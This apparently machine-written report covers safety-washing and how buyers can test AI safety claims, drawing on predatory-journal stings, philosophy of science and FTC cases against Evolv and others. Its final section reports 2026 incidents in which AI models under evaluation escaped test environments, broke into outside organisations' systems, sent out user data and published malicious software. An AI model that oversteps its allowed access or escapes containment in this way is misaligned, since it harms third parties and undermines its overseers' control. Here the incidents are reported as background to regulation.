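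Cobey and colleagues ran a larger and better-controlled test in 2018. With permission, they took a paper that some of them had already published in *Nature* and submitted it to 602 biomedical journals, split almost evenly between suspected predatory, open-access and subscription journals. Half the journals received a plain Word version and half received a version in *Nature*'s layout, which should have made it obvious at a glance that the paper was already published. A journal passed if it promptly rejected the paper for ethical reasons, such as plagiarism or duplicate publication.

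Within about a month, only four journals had accepted the paper, all suspected of being predatory. But only 133 of the 602 journals (22%) had passed. Of the rest, 294 had not replied, and many had rejected the paper for other reasons, most often because it was outside their subject.

| Type of journal | Submissions | Replies | Passed | Share of submissions | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
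| Suspected predatory | 201 | 46 | 21 | 10% | 46% |
| Open access | 199 | 127 | 51 | 26% | 40% |
| Subscription | 202 | 135 | 61 | 30% | 45% |

The comparison depends almost entirely on how missing replies are counted. The suspected journals did much worse than the others if a missing reply counts as a failure, but about as well among journals that replied. Some that didn't reply may have closed, since the researchers took most of the suspected journals from an archived copy of Beall's list. The test probably also understates how many journals can recognise a copied paper, because an editor who spotted the problem may have sent a standard rejection letter.

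Of the suspected journals that replied, under 9% accepted this paper, whereas 69% of Bohannon's targets had accepted the fake one. The journals may have improved in five years, or they may have been wary of reprinting an article that belonged to a large publisher with lawyers but still willing to print a fake one that belonged to nobody. A journal can pass one test and fail the other, so neither result is a general measure of its honesty.

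### When a list flags the wrong journal

Stings are slow and deceive editors who have not agreed to take part, so several groups have tried to automate detection instead. Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), in *An open automation system for predatory journal detection*, trained software on the websites of 833 blacklisted and 1,213 whitelisted journals and publishers. It looks for words that are more common on the suspect sites. Candidates include "international", "universal" and "global". Many honest journals also call themselves international, and the researchers describe the output as a reference rather than a verdict. Florath describes a 2025 system that also uses website design and publication data. Its false-positive rate was about 24%.

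Florath's own study, from November 2026, shows how a false positive can distort a conclusion about a whole field. The study used software to check the journals and conferences cited in 167,727 papers posted on arXiv in 2025 against 22 databases, nine of which were lists of suspected predatory journals, conferences or publishers. Of 8.7 million references, 0.068% matched at least one of the nine lists. In mathematics the figure was 0.287%, so mathematicians appeared to cite predatory journals at about four times the overall rate.

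The *Journal of Scientific Computing*, a legitimate Springer Nature journal, accounted for 91.4% of the matches in mathematics. Algeria's national list of predatory journals includes that name, but the web address beside it leads to what appears to be a clone, a site that copies a real journal's name to attract its authors. Across all fields, 1,719 references matched this entry and no other list, and Florath traced all of them to the genuine journal. Without them, the match rate in mathematics falls to 0.025%, below the average.

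The software's final classification of the journal was correct, because at least seven other databases outweighed the Algerian list. But combining sources did not prevent every error. Florath compared serial numbers for the references that the software had first classified as predatory and found that for 19.6% of them, the evidence seemed to be about a different journal. Half of the references had no serial number to compare. The software could also be too lenient. Among journals that DOAJ had removed for poor practice and that none of the nine lists named, it classified 67% as legitimate, although removal from DOAJ does not prove that a journal is predatory. Florath wrote the software, which is a conflict of interest, but reported these results even though they reflect poorly on it.

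False positives matter most when predatory journals are rare. Suppose a hypothetical checklist flags 90% of predatory journals and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate ones. If 700 of 1,000 journals are predatory, it flags 630 of them and 30 legitimate ones, so 95% of its warnings are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are predatory, it flags 9 of them and 99 legitimate ones, so 92% of its warnings are wrong. A buyer therefore cannot judge a checklist without some idea of how common the problem is.

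Much of the harm falls on new journals. A journal has to operate for a year before it can apply to DOAJ or join the Committee on Publication Ethics, a body that sets standards for editors. Until then, an honest new journal lacks the credentials that authors look for, and if authors stay away, it may never build the record it needs to get them. Researchers who have published in a wrongly blacklisted journal can also be harmed. Florath withheld the results for individual papers because publishing them could turn a statistical finding into an accusation against named authors.

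Failing to identify a predatory journal can also harm people. Grudniewicz and colleagues describe a woman with breast cancer who had run out of standard treatments. Her alternative-medicine practitioner showed her an article about vitamin infusions, which gave her hope until a relative recognised the journal as predatory. *Predatory journals* (Laine, Babski and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by a group made up mostly of medical journal editors, warns that such journals can endanger the public by spreading unvetted health information. Warnings are therefore worth keeping despite false positives, as a reason to look more closely at a journal rather than to condemn it.

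### What carries over to AI safety vendors

A checklist for AI safety vendors could easily repeat the history of the 93 journal checklists. Its items might be a safety policy, a named head of safety and an advisory board, all of which a vendor with no working product could have in place within a week. The check on journal editors suggests a better test. A school district can write to two members of the advisory board, at addresses it finds for itself, and ask what they have reviewed. This takes ten minutes, but very few buyers do it.

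Lists of approved vendors will go out of date faster than lists of journals because AI products change so often. An entry that names a company without the product, the version and the date of the last check will soon be misleading. Two products can also share a name, as with the *Journal of Scientific Computing*, so a good report on one is not evidence about the other. Anyone who publishes a blacklist of vendors should expect legal threats. An institution that publishes its reasons and hears appeals is likely to withstand them better than one librarian did.

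A start-up with two employees, a plain website and no certificates may have built an excellent filter. A district that treats these traits as proof of safety-washing will tend to buy from whichever company has the largest marketing department. The district can instead offer to test the filter on conversations the start-up has not seen, which lets a good newcomer pass without a reputation. The stings suggest that the tester should include well-regarded products for comparison, decide in advance how to interpret a non-answer, and check that a product blocked a message for the right reason.

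The comparison with journals has limits. Researchers could calculate how often each warning sign appears in journals because there are thousands to count. There are far fewer AI safety vendors, and the percentages for journals do not apply to them. A safety-washed filter also usually blocks something, whereas a predatory journal may provide no review. Some authors knowingly take part in the deception by paying a bad journal for an extra line on a CV, but a district that buys a filter wants it to work. A company that buys a certificate to satisfy its own customers is more like those authors.

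A buyer can test a filter much more easily than an author can test a journal. A sting gives one answer per journal after weeks of waiting, and the journal's reviews stay private. A district can put a thousand messages through a filter in an afternoon and read every reply. Everyone agrees that a journal should reject a fake paper, but people disagree about how a filter should treat some messages. The district can settle those cases with its own teachers before the test begins.

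## Is there a general rule that separates real safety work from imitation?

None of the rules philosophers have proposed for separating science from pseudoscience can sort AI safety products into real and fake, but several help a buyer see what is wrong with a particular claim. Philosophers have looked for such a rule since Plato's time, and now call the task the demarcation problem.

### Popper's test and how to get round it

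The philosopher Karl Popper dated his interest in separating science from pseudoscience to 1919. That year, astronomers photographed a solar eclipse and found that the sun's gravity bent starlight as Albert Einstein had predicted. A different measurement would have counted heavily against Einstein's theory. The same year, Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. Pigliucci recounts in *The Demarcation Problem* that Adler said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that the new case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. Adler could have explained any child's case with his theory, so explaining this one was no evidence for it.

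Popper concluded that a scientific statement must be falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation would contradict it. "This filter blocks every reply that contains a phone number" is falsifiable, because one unblocked phone number would refute it. "Our platform supports responsible innovation" is not, because it is hard to think of anything on a pupil's screen that would contradict it.

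The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* reports that most people who work on the problem now agree that Popper's falsifiability criterion does not work. One difficulty is that a falsifiable claim can be false. Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), points out that researchers have tested astrology and thoroughly refuted it, which they could not have done if it were unfalsifiable. Popper answered that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its supporters refuse to accept a refutation. This answer is useful to a buyer because it shifts attention from how a vendor words a claim to what the vendor does when the claim fails.

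The other difficulty, which the physicist Pierre Duhem identified, is that scientists never test a theory in isolation. They derive a prediction from the theory together with assumptions about their instruments and the circumstances, so when the prediction fails they can blame an assumption, sometimes correctly. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws, supposed that something else was pulling on the planet, and soon discovered Neptune.

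A vendor whose filter fails a test can also blame something else, such as the tester's settings or an update to the underlying model, and the excuse may be true. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge such excuses. He argued that a research programme progresses if its revised theories lead to surprising predictions that come true, and degenerates if its supporters only patch it to fit facts they already know. A vendor that blames the settings can correct them and predict that the filter will pass a second test on new messages. If the filter fails again and the vendor offers a new excuse, the district has good reason to stop listening.

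### Laudan's case for giving up

Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argued that philosophers should stop searching for a rule that separates science from non-science. Aristotle had distinguished science from opinion by its certainty, but by the mid-nineteenth century most thinkers accepted that any scientific theory could turn out to be wrong. Philosophers then tried to define science by its method but could not agree on the method. The rules they proposed, such as "avoid ad hoc hypotheses", were too vague for anyone to tell when a scientist had broken them.

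Laudan thought that a proper criterion for science would set conditions that were each necessary and together sufficient. A field that fails a necessary condition is not a science, but a field can meet one without being a science. Meeting a sufficient condition shows that a field is a science, though a field that fails it may still be one.

It would be hard to find necessary and sufficient conditions for real AI safety work. Having published test results, for example, is neither sufficient nor necessary, because a company can publish tests of something trivial, and a serious researcher may be a year away from having anything to test.

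Openness fails as a general rule in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2023 proposal by Bright and Heesen that a claim is scientific to the extent that other researchers can freely examine and use it. By that standard, a company's secret research would be pseudoscience even if its methods and results were flawless. Secrecy does not make a test result wrong, though it does give a buyer good reason to put little weight on the test.

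Laudan wanted people to drop the word "pseudoscience" and ask instead when a claim is well confirmed. Chaudhuri (2016), in *On Science, pseudoscience and String theory*, reads this as a new version of the old problem, with reliable and unreliable knowledge in place of science and pseudoscience. The change suits buyers, because a school district doesn't need to know whether a company does "real safety work" if it can find out whether the company's filter stops dangerous replies.

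### Clusters and degrees

Many philosophers accept that no single criterion works but still think the distinction is worth drawing. Boudry's *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error* describes a growing consensus that there is "no silver bullet". Pigliucci argues that Laudan asked for the wrong kind of definition. Wittgenstein observed that no set of conditions covers everything people call a game. Many games have a winner, for example, but solitaire does not need one. People still learn the concept from examples and use it without trouble. Pigliucci thinks that science is also a cluster of overlapping features, and that a field can have more or fewer of them.

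Pigliucci starts by rating fields on two scales, the strength of their evidence and the soundness of their theory. Particle physics is high on both and astrology is low on both. String theory has sophisticated mathematics but so far no new evidence, while many social sciences have plenty of evidence and incomplete theories. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence falls in between, among what he calls proto-sciences.

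AI safety work varies in the same two ways. Engineers may have measured a filter's performance thoroughly without being able to explain why it works, and a mathematician may have proved a theorem about idealised AI systems that nobody has yet applied to a real one. Both are real safety work. A buyer should be most suspicious of a product that is marketed confidently but has neither good measurements nor a coherent explanation.

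Hansson defines a claim as pseudoscientific if it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge available on its subject and belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge. Safety-washing is similar in that its claims also go beyond the evidence. But under Hansson's definition, a scientist who botches one experiment has done bad science, not pseudoscience, because the error isn't part of a doctrine. Safety-washing doesn't require a doctrine, since a company can do it with a single sentence.

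Hansson's definition also leaves the verdict to specialists, because applying it requires knowing what the most reliable knowledge is. Lists of warning signs are meant to help everyone else. One of Hansson's lists includes handpicked examples, unwillingness to test, and tests arranged so that they can only confirm a theory. A buyer could look for all three in a vendor's demonstration. But such lists tend to grow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one researcher collected 70 criteria from 21 published lists, and nobody has a principled way to weight them, which was also a weakness of the journal checklists. Boudry suggests concentrating on the ways people create a false impression of reliability, because these are fewer and are similar in every field.

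Anyone who proposes a general criterion for AI safety also has little to check it against. Philosophers who disagree about criteria agree almost unanimously about cases such as astrology and homeopathy, and Pigliucci checks criteria against that agreement, since a good one should reproduce most of it. People who work on AI safety have no comparable list of agreed fakes. They disagree even about Anthropic, which came first in one safety ranking but which more than a thousand people have declared unsafe.

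### How a novice can choose between experts

If only specialists can judge some claims, the buyer has to decide which specialist to believe. For example, a vendor's chief scientist might tell a school district that a filter is reliable, while an outside researcher says that it is not. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which the novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which the novice can, and considers five sources of evidence for making the choice.

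The district can listen to them argue. It cannot judge the technical points, but it can notice whether one answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that a well-prepared debater will always outshine a real expert who doesn't also debate well. A vendor can hire a skilled debater. The district will learn more by asking a plain question, such as whether anyone has tested the filter in long conversations, than by judging the debate.

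It can also count the other experts on each side, but numbers matter only if those experts are at least partly independent. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the filter works, and let *X* and *Y* be recommendations from two experts. The likelihood ratio for both recommendations together is:

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

A second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right. In an invented example, 30% of filters work, and each expert recommends 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. One recommendation raises the chance that a particular filter works from 30% to 63%. A second raises it to 87% if that expert tested the filter separately, but leaves it at 63% if the expert only read the first one's report. Likewise, if five members of an advisory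 board all relied on the vendor's slides, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one member's recommendation.

Goldman's third source is credentials and the opinions of other experts. Levy notes that long disputes usually have people with excellent credentials on both sides, and that people who want to mislead the public have set up their own institutions and prizes. Real credentials can also be irrelevant. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that the vendor's scientist can build a filter, but weaker evidence that the scientist knows how a distressed 13-year-old writes.

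The fourth is the experts' interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of the reports funded by drug companies. This does not prove the companies distorted anything, since they may have chosen to study their most promising drugs. But the district should give less weight to the vendor's scientist praising the filter than to the same scientist admitting that it has a serious weakness. It should also ask whether the outside researcher sells a rival product. Levy objects that both sides in a dispute usually have an interest in the outcome and that a novice cannot weigh one side's interest against the other's. The objection is weaker when one expert's salary depends on the sale and the other has nothing to gain.

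Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. A novice can therefore recognise an astronomer's skill by checking old predictions against what happened. Track records are harder to judge for safety products, because a pupil who comes to no harm might have been fine without the filter.

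The district can create its own small track record by asking both experts to write down how many of 1,000 dangerous replies the filter will miss before testing it. If the vendor's scientist says 10, the researcher says 80 and the filter misses 74, the district needs no technical training to see that the researcher knew the product better. One good prediction could be luck, so the district should repeat the test with different messages.

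Levy concludes that novices cannot apply Goldman's criteria where they most need them, and that a novice who tries is much like an expert judging a field outside their own. Levy's main examples are long public disputes over issues such as climate change, in which some people work hard to keep novices confused. Claims that a company can keep control of far more powerful AI seem to resemble these disputes, partly because there are no outcomes yet to count. But Levy accepts that a record of repairs helps a novice choose between two mechanics, and buying a filter is more like choosing a mechanic.

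### When nobody agrees what safety requires

The reader who objected to Vaintrob's essay, *Beware safety-washing*, gave a reason to doubt the whole idea of safety-washing. People can show that a company's green advertising is misleading by measuring its carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. The reader gave the example of a researcher who takes the dangers of AI seriously but finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy, and so works on harms from existing systems. That researcher is sincerely trying to make AI safer, yet critics with other priorities could call the work safety-washing.

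A reply questioned whether people know the right approach to the climate or to humane food. It also distinguished people who work on bias because they think it is important from those who choose it because the other safety problems look too hard. That distinction is fair, but it depends on motives a buyer cannot see.

It is better to judge single claims than whole approaches. Checking a claim doesn't settle which approach to safety is right, but people who disagree about that can still agree on the result, just as people who disagree about nuclear power can agree on how much carbon dioxide a factory released. Suppose a vendor claims that its tool narrows the gap between a hiring model's error rates for men and for women from eight percentage points to two. Someone who thinks bias has nothing to do with AI safety can still measure the gap, and if it is still eight points, the vendor is wrong.

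This answer covers only part of the objection. A foundation can't use it to decide whether to fund work on bias or on controlling future systems. No one can yet test the claim that a careful company at the front of the field makes the world safer. Critics can check whether such a company kept its promises, but any remaining disagreement is about strategy, and they should say so instead of accusing it of safety-washing. How many dangerous replies a school should accept is also a judgement about values, which measurement can't settle.

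### Rewriting a slogan as a claim

Suppose a vendor advertises that its platform "ensures aligned AI". "Aligned" might mean polite, obedient, unbiased or safe for children. If the chatbot encourages a pupil to self-harm, the vendor can answer that the pupil misused it, or that "aligned" meant something else, without ever having to admit that the claim was false.

A district could ask the vendor to fill in five details. The answers below are invented.

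| Detail | In the slogan | In the rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Our platform" | Version 3.2 of the filter, at its default settings, on the district's own chatbot |
| Hazard | Not stated | Replies that encourage self-harm or explain how to do it |
| Conditions | Not stated | Conversations of up to 60 messages with pupils aged 11 to 18 |
| Threshold | "Ensures", which implies perfection | The filter misses at most 2% of dangerous replies and blocks at most 2% of harmless replies about health |
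| Result that would refute it | None | 29 or more misses in 1,000 dangerous replies, or 29 or more wrongly blocked in 1,000 harmless ones |

The limit on blocked harmless replies prevents the vendor from passing the test with a filter that blocks everything. Each reply should come from a different conversation, and the district's counsellors should decide which replies are dangerous before anyone runs the filter. They should also agree on the settings with the vendor in advance. Otherwise the vendor can use Duhem's escape route and blame a failed test on the set-up.

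The limit is 29 instead of 21 to allow for bad luck. A filter that misses exactly 2% of dangerous replies would miss 20 in 1,000 on average, but 29 or more in about 3% of tests. A filter that misses 4% would reach 29 about 97% of the time, so the test is good at catching a product twice as bad as its maker claims. It is much worse at catching small exaggerations, since a filter that misses 2.5% would stay below 29 about 75% of the time. A district that cares about that difference needs a larger test.

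Writing such a claim takes almost no effort, and a language model could produce one for a filter that doesn't exist. By Spence's reasoning, the wording alone is therefore a poor signal. The claim is useful because it lets someone other than the vendor run the test, and everyone will know how to interpret the result.

If the filter fails, the vendor may have made an honest error and should withdraw or correct the claim. A vendor that sees the result and still leaves the 2% figure in its brochure is safety-washing.

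### Where this test goes wrong

Early research often has nothing to measure. A researcher who is still working out what it would mean for an AI system to hide its intentions cannot name a threshold or a result that would prove the idea wrong. A strict test can reject such work, as it does with string theory. Chaudhuri applies three criteria, including Popper's, and concludes that string theory is not science, whereas Pigliucci treats it as sound theory that still lacks evidence. Popper thought that untestable ideas could develop into testable ones.

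The AI researcher is not safety-washing as long as the work is described as unfinished. It becomes safety-washing when someone sells it as protection. A foundation can reasonably fund the project and ask what findings would lead the researcher to give it up, but a school district should wait until there is something to test.

The test also lets through precise claims about trivial matters. "Our filter blocks every message that contains one of these 50 words" names a system and a threshold, and one missed message would refute it. The claim may be true, but many pupils in distress will use none of those words.

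A trivial success can make a much larger claim look credible. Scorzato (2016) gives the example of an invented physicist, Lucky Furbetto, who changes Einstein's theory of gravity so that it still matches every measurement so far but predicts disaster on a certain date. Furbetto then adds assumptions that correctly predict three lottery numbers. The theory is falsifiable and its lottery predictions are impressive, but they give no reason to believe the disaster prediction. Scorzato would reject the theory because simpler assumptions explain the same facts. A buyer can ask the vendor how blocking 50 words leads to "aligned AI", and will probably find that most of the argument is missing.

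Another safeguard is comparison with something very simple. Researchers had extracted a rough map of the world from a language model's internal activity, and some people took this as a sign that the model understood geography. In response, *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) described feeding noisy map coordinates, mixed with other data, into a small, untrained neural network and still being able to extract approximate locations. Such a map is therefore poor evidence of understanding. A district can make a similar comparison by running a plain list of banned words through the same test as the expensive filter. If the list does nearly as well, the test was too easy or the filter is not worth the money.

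Finally, a claim about one hazard does not cover any others. A chatbot whose filter meets the self-harm claim could still give a pupil's address to a stranger or help one child bully another. The district needs a separate claim for each hazard it worries about, and it cannot write one for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

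## What happens when a safety claim is tested in law?

Anyone who makes a precise safety claim in the United States must already have evidence for it, even if no buyer asks to see it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces this duty under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Act covers AI products even if it does not mention AI, and the FTC has used it on behalf of schools as well as individual shoppers.

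### What a regulator must show

A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC does not have to show that the seller meant to mislead anyone or that any particular buyer believed the claim.

Objective claims carry a further duty, called substantiation. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the seller needs a reasonable basis for the claim before publishing it. Suppose a vendor advertises that its filter catches 98% of dangerous replies but doesn't test it until a month later. Even if the result is 98%, the vendor broke the rule for that month. Violating this duty therefore closely matches the definition of safety-washing.

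The FTC can win by proving that a claim was false or that the seller lacked adequate evidence for it. The second is often easier to prove, because investigators can start with the seller's own files and may not need to run a test. To decide how much evidence a claim needs, the FTC considers factors such as the harm to buyers if the claim is false, the cost of getting good evidence, and what experts in the field would accept. A seller that advertises independent tests must have them.

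Vague praise is much harder to challenge legally. A court would probably treat "our platform supports responsible innovation" as ordinary sales talk. Brinsa, a consultant, suggests that words such as "sandboxed" and "monitored" could be harmless in one setting but a testable claim in another, such as a sales presentation to a company that will run the product.

The FTC can also act against an unfair practice when the seller has made no claim, but it must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. General anxiety about advanced AI would not meet that test.

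Companies usually settle, often without admitting anything, so no court has held a trial on the allegations in the four settled cases below.

### Evolv's scanners in schools

In November 2024, the FTC filed a complaint against Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company that sells a walk-through security scanner called Evolv Express. According to the complaint, schools made up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners. The FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised the scanner as able to detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, so that pupils could walk through without emptying their pockets. The FTC also alleged that Evolv had claimed its use of AI made the scanners faster and more accurate than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%.

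In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which an attacker then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that rate applied to each person, a school with 1,000 unarmed pupils would have to check about 500 of them every morning. Without a scanner, staff could do the same number of searches by choosing half the pupils at random, and they would find a single hidden knife half the time.

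In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting to catch more knives, but told schools that the setting would still miss some, would cause more false alarms and might require more staff. Evolv also suggested using conveyor belts to divert harmless items, which would make the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on. EFF, a digital-rights group, quotes the complaint, according to which calling the Express scanners weapons detectors was "solely a marketing distinction", because they detect only metal.

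#### A "fully independent" test

The complaint's second count concerned a report on the scanners by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) recounts that Evolv promoted the report as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences.

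If these allegations are true, the report did not meet the basic conditions for an independent test, though a school official could not have learned this by reading it. The official could have asked the center in writing who designed the test and whether Evolv had seen a draft. Even a false answer would have given the school a written statement to rely on later.

Public buyers committed large sums to the scanners. NBC Chicago reported that the school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million to install them in five high schools. District data showed that the scanners had detected five knives and repeatedly raised alarms over items such as laptops. Finding the knives is a real benefit, but the number doesn't show how many the scanners missed. Government Technology reported that Baltimore's school system signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract while the FTC was already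 investigating.

#### What the order changed

Evolv settled, and a federal court approved the settlement order on December 5, 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), permanently bars Evolv from making claims about weapons detection, false alarms, labour costs or test results unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The FTC may also send people posing as customers to check what Evolv tells them.

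Evolv had to let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Baltimore had signed too late to qualify. The order also excluded any school that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more scanners, or deployed additional ones more than 45 days after the first. Presumably the FTC thought these schools had had a chance to see how the scanners performed. As a result, a district that tested the product carefully before buying had less protection than one that relied on Evolv's marketing.

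The order did not require Evolv to pay anything. Ferguson explains that the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the part of the FTC Act used in this case allows only injunctions. The FTC won its order of more than $50 million against the journal publisher OMICS before that ruling. The FTC can seek refunds under another part of the Act, but usually only after a longer process.

Even the right to cancel was disputed. Without the order, Evolv could have demanded all the remaining fees from a school that left early. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supported the complaint but argued that the FTC had no power to rewrite contracts that contained no right to cancel. Ferguson considered the provision lawful but "on the very edge" of the agency's authority.

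In *Evolv Announces Resolution of FTC Inquiry* (2024), Evolv Technology disagreed with the allegations, admitted no wrongdoing and described the dispute as being about past marketing language. It said that the right to cancel could affect about 237 of its 5,323 installed scanners, and that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. That reading of the complaint is generous, because in Ferguson's summary the FTC alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. But the FTC did not allege that the scanners never found weapons, and Evolv pointed to recent cases in which they had helped schools find guns.

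Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reported that schools were keeping the scanners. An investment fund affiliated with the publisher owned Evolv shares and stood to gain from good news. A school may keep the scanners because they work, or because replacing them would be expensive and embarrassing. According to StateScoop, the FTC had been investigating Evolv since October 2023. The order came more than two years after the stabbing.

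### Three claims that came down to a number

The FTC's cases against IntelliVision and Workado, and the Texas attorney general's settlement with Pieces Technologies, depended on figures that a careful buyer could have questioned.

| Product | Claim | What the regulator alleged | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision's facial recognition software, used in home security | Among the most accurate on the market, with zero gender or racial bias | It had no adequate evidence for either claim. | Reliable testing before any such claim |
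| Workado's detector of AI-written text | More than 98% accurate | It was about 53% accurate on AI-generated text that was not academic. | Reliable evidence before any such claim, and an email to customers about the order |
| Pieces's AI summaries of hospital patients' care | Fewer than 1 "severe hallucination" in 100,000 | The figure was "likely inaccurate". | An explanation of the figure, or support from an outside auditor |

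IntelliVision also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* noted that test results from NIST undermined the company's claims. NIST has compared facial recognition systems for years, so buyers can check a vendor's claims against public results. Buyers of school chatbot filters have no comparable results to consult. According to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, the FTC's order lasts 20 years, and each breach could bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744.

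The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) alleges that the model behind Workado's detector could classify only academic writing accurately, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. A coin toss would be right about half the time, so 53% accuracy is nearly worthless. The proposed order required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim about the detector, a requirement that would be useful for any safety product.

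*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cautions that the standard for reliable evidence of AI performance is still developing. A vendor that tests its filter honestly cannot yet be sure the FTC would accept the test.

#### Rare errors in hospital records

The Pieces case is the hardest of the four to judge. The company sold software to at least four major Texas hospitals and advertised two rates for hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements generated by an AI model. Healthcare Dive gives these as a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same number.

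Pieces told Healthcare Dive that its system picks summaries at random, a second AI flags those that may contain a severe error, and a physician reviews the flagged ones. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it can undercount them because the physician never sees the ones the second AI misses. If that AI catches only half the severe errors, the true rate is twice the one the physician finds.

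Supporting a claim of a very low error rate also takes a very large sample. Under the rule for perfect scores (3 divided by the number of trials), Pieces would need about 300,000 error-free summaries to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company said it had produced more than 5.4 million. That was a large enough sample, and a hospital could have asked how many of the summaries someone had checked against the full patient record.

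Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figures and paid no penalty. It accused the Texas attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement, and the accusation had some basis. In its press release, the office stated that Pieces "made deceptive claims", but then said only that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived" hospitals.

The remedy is more useful than the dispute over blame. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must either explain clearly what its figures mean or have an auditor substantiate them. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces may ask to end it after one.

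### The incidents that preceded the 2026 scrutiny

All four settled cases concerned products that companies had already sold. In 2026 regulators turned to the largest AI developers, after a series of incidents in which models under test affected real systems. Brinsa describes the first three incidents below, and Anthropic disclosed the fourth in its own report.

- From April, Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during evaluations for Anthropic. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. Anthropic found the incidents in late July.
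- On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The models had escaped their test environment through a software flaw that was previously unknown.
- On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had sent internal data to outside websites. The data included 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded.
- On October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

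One Claude model also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents. Many were failed attempts, most are not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The companies had reduced or removed the safeguards that customers normally get in both the Hugging Face break-in and the Claude intrusions. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what happened in its own tests.

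A system's escape from a test is relevant to a deception case if the company was telling customers at the time that its systems were contained, or did not disclose a risk that would have affected their decisions. The escape is not in itself a false claim to consumers.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Technology leaders had signed the White House accord on policing themselves only a day earlier (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Officials say the investigation began before OpenAI's July disclosure, so the incidents did not prompt it.

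On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The FTC also wants marketing materials, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. It reportedly plans to compel senior executives to answer questions. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, supported the Evolv settlement as a commissioner.

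*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names METR, an outside evaluator, alongside the two companies. According to Brinsa, the FTC plans to ask METR for information. The request does not mean the FTC suspects METR of anything, but it could make companies more careful about what they show an evaluator.

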